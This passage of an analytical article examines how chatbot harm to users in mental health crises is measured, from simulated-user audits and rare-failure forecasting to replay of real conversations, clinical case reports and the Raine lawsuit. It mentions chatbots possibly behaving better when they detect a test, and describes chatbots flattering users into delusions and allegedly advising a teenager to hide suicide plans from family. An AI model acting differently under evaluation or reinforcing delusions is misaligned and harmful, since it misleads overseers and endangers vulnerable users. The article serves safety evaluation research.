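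The crisis-stage study offers some evidence that failures cluster. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 red flags per conversation. If flags occurred independently at random, about 12% of conversations would have none (e^−2.1), but 52% had none. Some of this clustering arises because one reply can receive several flags and because some personas were harder than others. Still, the clustering suggests that the true share of clean conversations in OpenAI's test is higher than 40%.

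OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of simulated conversations with at least one violation and the number of replies in each conversation. It already grades every reply, so it wouldn't need to run a new test.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Doctors rated 44% of the messages from SIM-VAIL's simulated users as reading like those of a real person, another 36% as broadly plausible, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw one exchange at a time and judged whether they could imagine a real person writing the message. A set of messages can pass that test and still be unrepresentative, because it can leave out some kinds of users entirely.

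Simulated conversations can be much shorter than real ones. SIM-VAIL stopped after ten exchanges and the crisis-stage study after 20, whereas the groups of severe cases in Anthropic's study of real use often contained conversations of 30 to 200 exchanges. If a chatbot's behaviour deteriorates as a conversation goes on, short tests will miss some of the worst replies.

Simulated users also tend to stay on the subject. A persona written to express psychosis shows signs of it throughout the conversation. OpenAI's published rates suggest that perhaps one in seven messages from a real user in that group does. A real user may spend an hour on a cover letter and mention only once that a van is watching them. The chatbot then has far fewer chances to recognise the problem, but also fewer chances to make it worse.

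Other differences could push the results either way. Failures are more common with an adversarial user than with most real people, and probably also more common when a model is tested without the product's safeguards. But a language model playing a user may write more clearly than someone who hasn't slept for three days, which may make the symptoms easier for the chatbot to identify. We don't know how large any of these effects are, so we can't treat the failure rate among simulated users as an upper or lower limit on the rate among real users.

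*A clinically validated framework* makes a stronger claim, describing its results as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't include every form that mental illness takes. This is reasonable if it means that real users will encounter kinds of failure that the test missed. But failures may be less frequent in real use than in the test, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. The researchers describe these users as approximations, not calibrated copies of real patients.

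A chatbot might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. SIM-VAIL's researchers found no conversation in which a chatbot appeared to recognise the audit, but a chatbot could recognise it without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model pursues unintended goals. It also warns that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

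Comparing simulated users directly with real ones would be more informative than collecting more ratings of realism. Researchers could take conversations that people with a known diagnosis have agreed to share, build simulated users from those people's histories, and test them on the same version of the chatbot. The comparison would need to cover how much users disclose, how long they persist and, above all, how often the chatbot fails. Neither SIM-VAIL nor the crisis-stage study includes such a comparison. The crisis-stage study suggests using transcripts from real crisis services as a next step. This would help simulated users write more like real people, but people may talk differently to a trained counsellor than to a chatbot.

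### Clinicians disagree over the right reply

Every score also depends on a definition of a good reply, and clinicians don't fully agree on one, as the disagreement among OpenAI's experts showed. Some disagreement is inevitable because a short exchange leaves out much of what a clinician would want to know, such as whether the person has attempted suicide before.

Part of the dispute is about what a chatbot should try to do. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a set of safety behaviours, drawn up by four licensed mental health professionals, that includes inviting the person to continue the conversation. By that standard, researchers have criticised chatbots for closing conversations down as signs of risk increase. Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, criticised chatbots for the opposite reason. It found that follow-up questions and personalisation encouraged teenagers to stay with the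 chatbot when they should have been turning to people for help.

A reply that ends with "Do you want to tell me more about that?" could therefore gain a point in one test and lose one in another. Both criticisms may be right, since a chatbot can keep someone talking while helping them to contact another person. But test designers have to decide how to score a reply that does only one of these things. Tests can also conflict in how they score refusals to give information. RAND's researchers treated Gemini's refusal to answer low-risk questions as a fault, while a grader that checks only for disallowed content would not penalize it.

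A compliance score of 99.9% therefore means that an automated grader found almost no violations of OpenAI's policy, not that clinicians would approve of 99.9% of the replies. Disagreement among experts matters less for plainly dangerous replies than for the many that are merely unhelpful. This disagreement also limits how much weight anyone should give a change from, say, 96% to 98%.

In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, brought together AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, participants broadly agreed that companies should stop measuring their systems only against their own standards, and made a shared benchmark a near-term priority. This would make scores comparable between companies, but the benchmark would need to report where experts disagree, because giving each case a single correct answer would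 hide that disagreement.

### Weighting each group by its real share

Even with realistic users and an agreed standard, a test result would describe the mix of users that the testers chose. SIM-VAIL gives psychosis and OCD equal weight because that is a good way to compare them. To estimate failures among a chatbot's actual users, each group has to count in proportion to its share:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of users × failure rate in the group)

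The following example uses OpenAI's 2025 prevalence estimates and treats the groups as if they did not overlap. The failure rates are invented.

| Group | Share of weekly users | Failure rate | People affected, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10% | 84,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 5% | 90,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 2% | 36,000 |
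| Everyone else | 99.63% | 0.01% | about 120,000 |

A test with equal numbers from the three vulnerable groups would give a failure rate of 5.7%. Across all users, the rate is about 0.03%, or 330,000 people. Users with signs of psychosis or mania have the highest failure rate, but more users with suicidal planning are affected because that group is about twice as large. Users outside the three groups make up the largest number of those affected, even though their failure rate is only one in 10,000. Many of their failures may do no harm, but they will include people whose condition the classifier missed, and tests with vulnerable personas don't measure the failure rate for this group.

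Weighting can also change which model looks better. Suppose one model fails 10% of users with psychosis and 2% of users with depression, while a second fails 5% and 6%. With equal weights, the second model is slightly safer, at 5.5% against 6%. If nine in ten of the affected users have depression, the first is much safer, at 2.8% against 5.9%. SIM-VAIL found that chatbots differ in which users they handle badly, so this could happen with real products.

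Within each group, the intents also need to be weighted by their share of real conversations. SIM-VAIL gives its six intents equal weight too, so an intent that often leads to failures but is rare in real conversations would inflate the average. Companies could estimate these shares by classifying real conversations, as Anthropic did in its study of disempowerment, but none has published them for SIM-VAIL's categories.

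Two figures in OpenAI's July card suggest how much the mix can matter. From a roughly representative sample of past conversations, OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses would break its mental health policy. In the dynamic benchmark, 0.9% of the model's messages broke the policy, about 45 times the forecast rate. The gap reflects both the rarity of vulnerable users in ordinary traffic and the difficulty of the simulated conversations, but these two numbers alone don't show how much each contributes.

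Weighting also has a limit when the simulated user is adversarial. Testers can look up or estimate how many users have mania, and perhaps how many of those ask for help with a risky investment. But there is no such share for users who have mania and are following instructions to find a weakness in the chatbot. To get a failure rate they can weight, testers would need a second set of simulated users with the same conditions but no instruction to cause a failure. Running both sets on the same model would also show how much of the measured failure rate comes from that instruction.

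## Can rare failures be forecast from small tests?

Small tests can help forecast rare failures if they include the kinds of conversation in which those failures occur. Counting only failures leaves out queries that get a safe answer once but may get a harmful one on the fiftieth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast how a model will behave across far more queries than they test.

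### From near misses to a forecast

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that an answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. Testers estimate it by sampling many answers. If three of 1,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.3%. A test that sampled only one answer to that query would almost certainly miss the problem.

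Most of the risk comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries contains about one from the worst 0.1%, while a release that handles 100,000 queries contains about one from the worst 0.001%. The method estimates these extreme quantiles, the elicitation probabilities that only one query in n reaches, for an n much larger than the number of queries tested.

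It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm should fall along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

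The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, where S = 1/n:

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The printed paper has log n − b in the last line, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Reversing the score formula turns Q(n) back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

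Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting ten. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.22 and −1.93, which gives a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For 100,000 queries:

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 22.38) ÷ (−8.00) = −1.36

p = e^(−e^(1.36)) ≈ 0.02

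The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although the test, which tried each query once, may have produced no harmful answers. With the sign as printed, the same numbers would give about 99%.

The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the worst query in the test had an elicitation probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the two-point forecast would rise from 2% to about 6%. Fitting ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

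The straight line is also an assumption. Extreme value theory allows three kinds of tail, and only one, the Gumbel, produces this line. Jones and colleagues expect the line partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts perform.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

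They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. Ordinary queries therefore largely determine the curve's shape, including the part used to forecast the worst queries.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts that underestimated the worst query | 34% | 72% |
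| Average error for the share of queries that fail regularly | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.7 orders of magnitude |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. These are useful results for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A company would need to know whether its forecast was one of these large misses, and the method doesn't provide a margin of error.

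The main experiments also used a shortcut that would be hard to apply to conversations about delusions or suicide. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, directly from the probabilities it assigns to words. A harmful reply to someone with psychosis can take too many forms to list, so testers would have to generate many replies and judge each one.

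Jones and colleagues tested a version of this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and checking them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Recognising that a reply has reinforced a delusion is harder than finding a keyword. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe replies, harmless conversations would appear to have an elicitation probability of about 0.1%, and the forecast might reflect the judge's mistakes.

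The worst query also matters less for a chatbot with 1.2 billion users than for questions about weapons, where one harmful answer could be a catastrophe. At seven failures per million users, at least one failure is practically certain, so the company needs to know the expected number of failures. That number depends on the average elicitation probability across all queries. The forecast quantiles could help estimate this average, but the published experiments don't test that use.

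### Why the method cannot supply a missing group

The forecast still depends on test queries coming from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues leave changes in the mix of queries to later work.

If a company tests 1,000 randomly chosen messages, there is a 90% chance that none shows signs of psychosis or mania, given OpenAI's published rate of 0.01%. The ten highest scores would then come from other users, and the line fitted to those scores would describe how often the model fails those users.

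The error could be large. Suppose that among ordinary messages, the elicitation probability is one in 100 million at the one-in-100 mark and one in a million at the one-in-1,000 mark. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 0.04% for the worst of 100,000 messages. But if one message in 10,000 comes from someone with a delusion and the model reinforces the delusion 10% of the time, the true value is at least 10%. The real tail bends sharply where this group begins, and the ten highest scores don't show the bend.

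A larger random test would eventually include users with delusions, but adding more short, invented questions would not reach them, because the failure may depend on a hundred earlier messages in which the user and the chatbot built up the delusion together. Testers could instead apply the forecasting method to a separate sample of long conversations with these users, then weight the forecast by their share of chatbot use.

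### Changing the sample and correcting for it

An earlier approach searches for rare failures and then corrects the result to account for the search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the term "low-probability estimation" for the general problem of estimating the chance of an output so rare that ordinary random sampling would probably never produce it.

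One of their solutions is importance sampling. The tester draws more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and gives each a lower weight. The weight is the input's probability in the original mix divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of a delusion, and the tester raises the share to one in two. Each of these messages gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If a sample of 1,000 produces 50 failures, all in this group, the estimated rate across all messages is:

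50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Random sampling would need about five million messages to find as many failures. As with any oversampling, an error in the group's estimated prevalence carries over into the result.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates how often they would reach values that trigger the rare output. This method does not require finding a failure. The researchers let each method run the model about 65,000 times and checked the estimates against more than four billion random samples. Activation extrapolation and importance sampling both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

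The experiment was far simpler than a conversation with a person in crisis. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were mostly strings of unrelated word fragments, and the "failure" was outputting one particular fragment next. The probability of that failure ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching among a model's internal activations, but still estimates the probability of a single fragment.

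*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that studies whole answers and needs no access to the model's internals. RareTrap reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might find the most extreme 10% of answers, search near the prompts that produced them for the most extreme 10% of that group, and repeat. Four such stages would reach an event with a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, without waiting for it to appear at random. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

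This method works best when a failure varies in severity, because each stage needs a score that can increase. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, which software can score easily. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the probabilities "as estimates of deployment prevalence." Applying the method to delusions would require a reliable severity score and a realistic distribution of conversations.

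Finding realistic examples of a rare failure is difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways to generate transcripts that show a rare behaviour and that the original model would plausibly have produced. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples until it finds real examples and then trains the model on them. Testers most need help when the behaviour is very rare, but the baseline then takes a lot of computation.

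### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations could supply what invented queries lack. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or small beta tests, and OpenAI has since tested a direct way of using past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method. (Williams also led the earlier experiment with "gameable" users.)

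The researchers take a random user message from a past conversation and remove everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, so the company can compare the forecast with the outcome.

Unlike tests that continue selected conversations in which an older model did badly, a random sample preserves the ordinary mix of conversations. That mix includes long conversations, which are more likely to be chosen because they contain more messages. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, along with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional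 test conversations.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they revised the method after the model's release. Three of the categories directly concern vulnerable users. The "mental health" category covers responses in which the model mirrors, reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

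| Bad replies per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for the previous model | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

In all three categories, assuming no change from the previous model gave a better prediction than the replay. The replay's largest error was for emotional reliance, where it forecast a slight improvement. The problem instead got much worse, and the actual rate was three times the forecast.

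Chance may explain the error in the mental health forecast. If the forecast used all the roughly 200,000 conversations available from the previous model, its rate of 3.1 per 100,000 came from only about six bad replies. A count of six is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 6.5 per 100,000, which includes the actual 5.2. The emotional reliance forecast would have come from about 21 bad replies, too many for chance alone to explain its error.

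The replay beat the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was not better. It was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, giving the closer estimate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes for disallowed content, compared with seven for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the replay and the live product, and they expect to reduce those differences. OpenAI has continued to use representative conversations for forecasts, including in its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

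### What replay misses about vulnerable users

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. About one in 10,000 messages shows signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, so a random replay of 200,000 messages contains about 20 of them. The model would have to fail in 5% of these messages for the failure to reach OpenAI's limit. If the model failed in 1% of them, the failure would appear once in a million messages.

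GPT-5.4's actual mental health rate of 5.2 per 100,000 is well above this limit and about half the published share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The model did not necessarily fail in half of those messages, though. The grader's category also covers paranoid beliefs and delusions short of an emergency, the two figures come from different periods and sets of users, and some flagged replies may be harmless.

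Williams and colleagues suggest that future tests could catch rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. For example, a company could use a classifier to select 10,000 past messages with signs of psychosis or mania and replay them. If the chatbot failed on 1% of them, the company would find about 100 failures. It would need to replay 100 million randomly chosen messages to find the same number.

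The company would know the correct weights because it could count the share of all messages that the classifier flagged. False flags would make the test less efficient but not biased. Because the classifier could also miss cases, the company would have to replay a random sample of the unflagged messages too. It could then sample many replies to each selected conversation and apply the method of Jones and colleagues within the group. Neither paper tests this combination, but it would address the missing group far more directly than a longer extrapolation from ordinary users.

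OpenAI's sample included only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. People who confide suicidal plans may be more likely than others to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, although no published figures show whether they are. The comparison after release can't reveal any resulting bias because it leaves out the same users.

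People who agreed to help improve a model may not have expected a company to select a conversation about their crisis and replay it thousands of times. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and reported only aggregate results. Researchers studying crisis conversations specifically would have a stronger reason to ask for specific permission, but doing so would probably make the sample smaller and less typical.

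Replay also tests only one new reply. The earlier turns contain the old model's answers, so the test can't show whether the new model would have challenged a delusion at the start or encouraged it sooner. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates from simulating several turns. Those experiments concerned the estimates in general, so they are weak evidence about the few conversations in which a belief develops over weeks.

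Outside researchers have fewer conversations to test. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to release their anonymised chats. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data, but still identified the better of two models 64% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use. If signs of psychosis or mania were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, a test of 100,000 messages would contain about ten examples, too few for an outsider to check a company's forecast for this group.

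## Do chatbots cause these crises or encounter them?

Chatbots encounter many crises that would have happened without them. They may also cause some crises and worsen others, but the clinical and survey evidence so far can't show how many.

The number of users in crisis therefore doesn't measure how many people a chatbot has harmed. An email service with 1.2 billion weekly users would also carry messages from people who are suicidal or psychotic, and nobody would conclude that email had made them ill. OpenAI's weekly estimates, 0.15% of users for suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, combine people whom ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it didn't affect. The number harmed could be much smaller than the number in crisis, but the email comparison doesn't show that it is zero, because a chatbot replies to its users.

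A chatbot harmed someone if they would have been better off otherwise, but people in this debate have different alternatives in mind. Some compare the chatbot with no chatbot at all, and others compare it with one that replied well. The two comparisons can give different answers, because a reply can be better than no reply and still worse than the one a safer model would have given. Critics of pre-release testing mainly need the comparison with a safer model, because better tests could have led the company to release one. The comparison with no chatbot is the one a government needs when deciding whether to keep some people off chatbots.

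### How many people would die by suicide anyway?

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in WHO's *Suicide data* that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year its figures cover. That is 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people after adjustment for differences in age, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a statement from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. If ChatGPT's weekly users had the same rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the number of deaths would be:

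1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 a year

That is about 2,050 deaths a week, many among people who had used ChatGPT in the preceding days. WHO also suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it, which would mean over two million attempts a year among these users.

The true baseline could be quite different because ChatGPT's users don't have the same mix of ages and countries as the world's population. A rate of 7 deaths per 100,000 would mean 84,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 12 would mean 144,000.

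If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 1,070 more or fewer people would die each year. Reports of individual cases would not reveal either effect. The extra deaths would look like the other 106,800 among users, some of which would also involve long conversations about suicide. Prevented deaths would be even harder to detect, because coroners have no death to investigate when someone decides to live after a good reply.

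National statistics wouldn't reveal a 1% effect either. The global suicide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people between 2019 and 2021, a change of about 1%, before ChatGPT existed. WHO has records good enough to use directly for only 86 of the 183 countries in its estimates. It has to model the rates for the others, which account for about 61% of suicides.

Researchers could instead assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, and follow both groups for a year. The table shows how many people they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance.

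| Change in suicide risk | Extra deaths a year among 1.2 billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,070 | about 1.8 billion |
| 5% | about 5,300 | about 72 million |
| 20% | about 21,400 | about 4.9 million |
| 100% | 106,800 | about 260,000 |

Counting suicide attempts instead of deaths would make the study about twenty times smaller, but it would still need roughly 240,000 people per group to detect a 20% change. Only 981 people completed the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. A trial that size could find no difference in suicides even if chatbots had a large effect.

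Researchers could also look for an effect when a chatbot changes abruptly. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the world rate, about 366 of them would have died by suicide in those three days, and chance would typically move that number by about 19 in either direction. A 20% rise, or about 73 deaths, would have stood out from this variation, but a 5% rise would not. To check, researchers would need to link death records to ChatGPT accounts, and they would still miss any effect that took weeks to appear.

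### What doctors have seen

Case reports are the weakest evidence about how often chatbots do harm, but they can show in detail how a chatbot might contribute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose illness was explained mainly by drug use. The patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and thought it had influenced the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deterioration. A chatbot that leads someone to reject treatment could do serious harm even if it didn't start the illness.

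*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events is clearer but the cause isn't. A 13-year-old girl arrived at a London hospital after a week with a cold, no sleep, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone returned her romantic feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

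The conversations came before her symptoms and matched some of them in subject, so the chatbot plausibly shaped what she believed. This is weaker evidence that the chatbot made her psychotic, because delusions often draw on whatever a person has been reading or watching. She also had a low fever and a fast heart rate, and her doctors investigated possible physical causes.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis. It concludes that the cases the term describes can suggest mechanisms, such as flattery that reinforces a delusion, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

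Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues at Aarhus University later looked for such cases in the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients.

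Two of the researchers read these notes independently. They judged that notes on 38 patients were compatible with potentially harmful effects, including 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped their mental health, such as for company, to talk through problems or to learn about their illness. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

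The 38 patients are 0.07% of those in the records. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers nearly three years and several conditions, and it depends on what doctors wrote down. Only 0.23% of patients had any note mentioning a chatbot, and the true share who used one was surely much higher. The ratio of 38 to 32 also doesn't measure the balance of harm and benefit, since a doctor has more reason to record that a patient's delusion involves ChatGPT than that the patient enjoys talking to it.

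The researchers' criteria for potential harm were also broad. They included cases in which a chatbot was the object of a delusion, but people with psychosis have also had delusions about radios and televisions, and the broadcasts were not considered the cause. The researchers say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

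Østergaard goes further in Aarhus University's *New research*, arguing that chatbots appear to contribute significantly to entrenching delusions and that enough is known to call them risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as advice to patients, because a warning needs less proof than a claim about cause. But patients who find chatbots helpful would lose that help if they followed the advice.

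### What chat logs can add

Doctors usually hear about these conversations afterwards, but chat logs record who said what and when. Mills Rodrigo describes two papers, not yet peer-reviewed, in which Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions. They found that both sides contributed. In their account, the user may begin a delusion, but the chatbot then "acts as a flywheel that perpetuates the delusion over time".

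Chat logs are better evidence of a mechanism than a patient's memory of the conversation. They bear most directly on whether chatbots prolong delusions, since a log can show a user expressing doubt and the chatbot talking them out of it. But everyone in the sample had become delusional, and logs from 19 people who wrote just as much and stayed well might contain similar flattery. Without that comparison, nobody can tell which chatbot behaviors make delusions more likely and which are simply common in long conversations.

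Many of the logs came from the Human Line Project, which has collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries, most of them involving ChatGPT. ChatGPT received about 71% of all visits to generative AI services in late 2025, according to Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, so it would account for most of the stories even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors.

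### Do chatbots make young adults depressed?

Unlike case reports and donated logs, surveys include people who are well, so they allow a comparison. In a survey published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026, researchers at Rutgers and Harvard asked 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 about their mental health and chatbot use. About 34% had ever used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. According to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026), these recent users were 2.2 times as likely as other respondents to have significant depressive symptoms and 88% more likely to have anxiety symptoms.

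The obvious explanation is that people look for support when they feel bad. That alone could produce a difference as large as the one in the survey. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young adults are depressed, and that 40% of them and 23% of the others turn to a chatbot for support:

- 281 people use a chatbot, and 120 of them (43%) are depressed.
- 719 people don't, and 180 of them (25%) are depressed.

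The odds of depression are then 2.2 times as high among users (120 to 161) as among non-users (180 to 539), although the chatbots affected nobody's mood. Surveys often report odds ratios, which news articles tend to describe as "times as likely", but users in this example are only 1.7 times as likely to be depressed.

Even a helpful chatbot could look harmful in such a survey. If the chatbots had cured ten of the 120 depressed users, 39% of users would still be depressed, compared with 25% of everyone else. The survey is good evidence that many young adults with depression use chatbots for support, but it can't show whether the chatbots made them better or worse.

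The study gives some evidence on whether chatbots replace human contact. Recent users were 50% more likely than others to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have asked family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. This counts against the idea that most of them talk only to a machine. But people with more symptoms might be expected to see professionals more often, so a few users may have turned to a chatbot instead. Jon-Patrick Allem, the study's senior researcher, suggests that the cost of care or difficulty getting it may also contribute.

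Following the same people over time would show whether their chatbot use or their symptoms increased first, but this could also mislead. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as possible harms that may come before a more serious decline. They can also be signs that an illness has already begun. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less and spend the extra hours talking to a chatbot. A study that started only after chatbot use rose would record heavy use followed by mania, even if the mania had caused the heavy use. Researchers would need to regularly measure sleep and mood from well before the increase in use.

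Random assignment solves this problem because it separates chatbot use from people's reasons for it. But everyone in the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial had to use the chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of use but not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

### The Raine case

Courts have to rule on the cause of individual deaths without waiting for such studies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, and their case has become the best known of its kind.

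Tuquero, who covers both sides, reports the parents' allegations that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his despair, gave him information about suicide methods and advised him not to let his family see a sign of what he was planning. By March 2025, according to their complaint, he was spending about four hours a day using it.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said the complaint quoted selectively from the conversations, and it gave the court full transcripts under seal. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized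 use" of the product.

Both sides' facts could all be true without settling the question of cause. A bad reply may most affect a person already at high risk, and a hundred good replies don't undo the harm of a later one that helps with a plan. But harmful replies don't prove that he would have lived without them. Juries in California usually consider whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which allows for other causes.

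Population studies couldn't show whether a chatbot caused a particular person's suicide. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 20%, one in six suicides among users would be extra deaths (0.2 ÷ 1.2), but no statistic could identify which ones. Judging a single case would require the person's chat transcripts and testimony from people who knew them.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raine case, be coordinated, according to Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request for coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge took charge of them. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination assert that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", a much stronger claim than the evidence supports, according to *The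 Parallel Consultation*. OpenAI asked the public that month to reserve judgment, saying early filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As of December 1, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability won't apply. No trial date is known for the Raine case.

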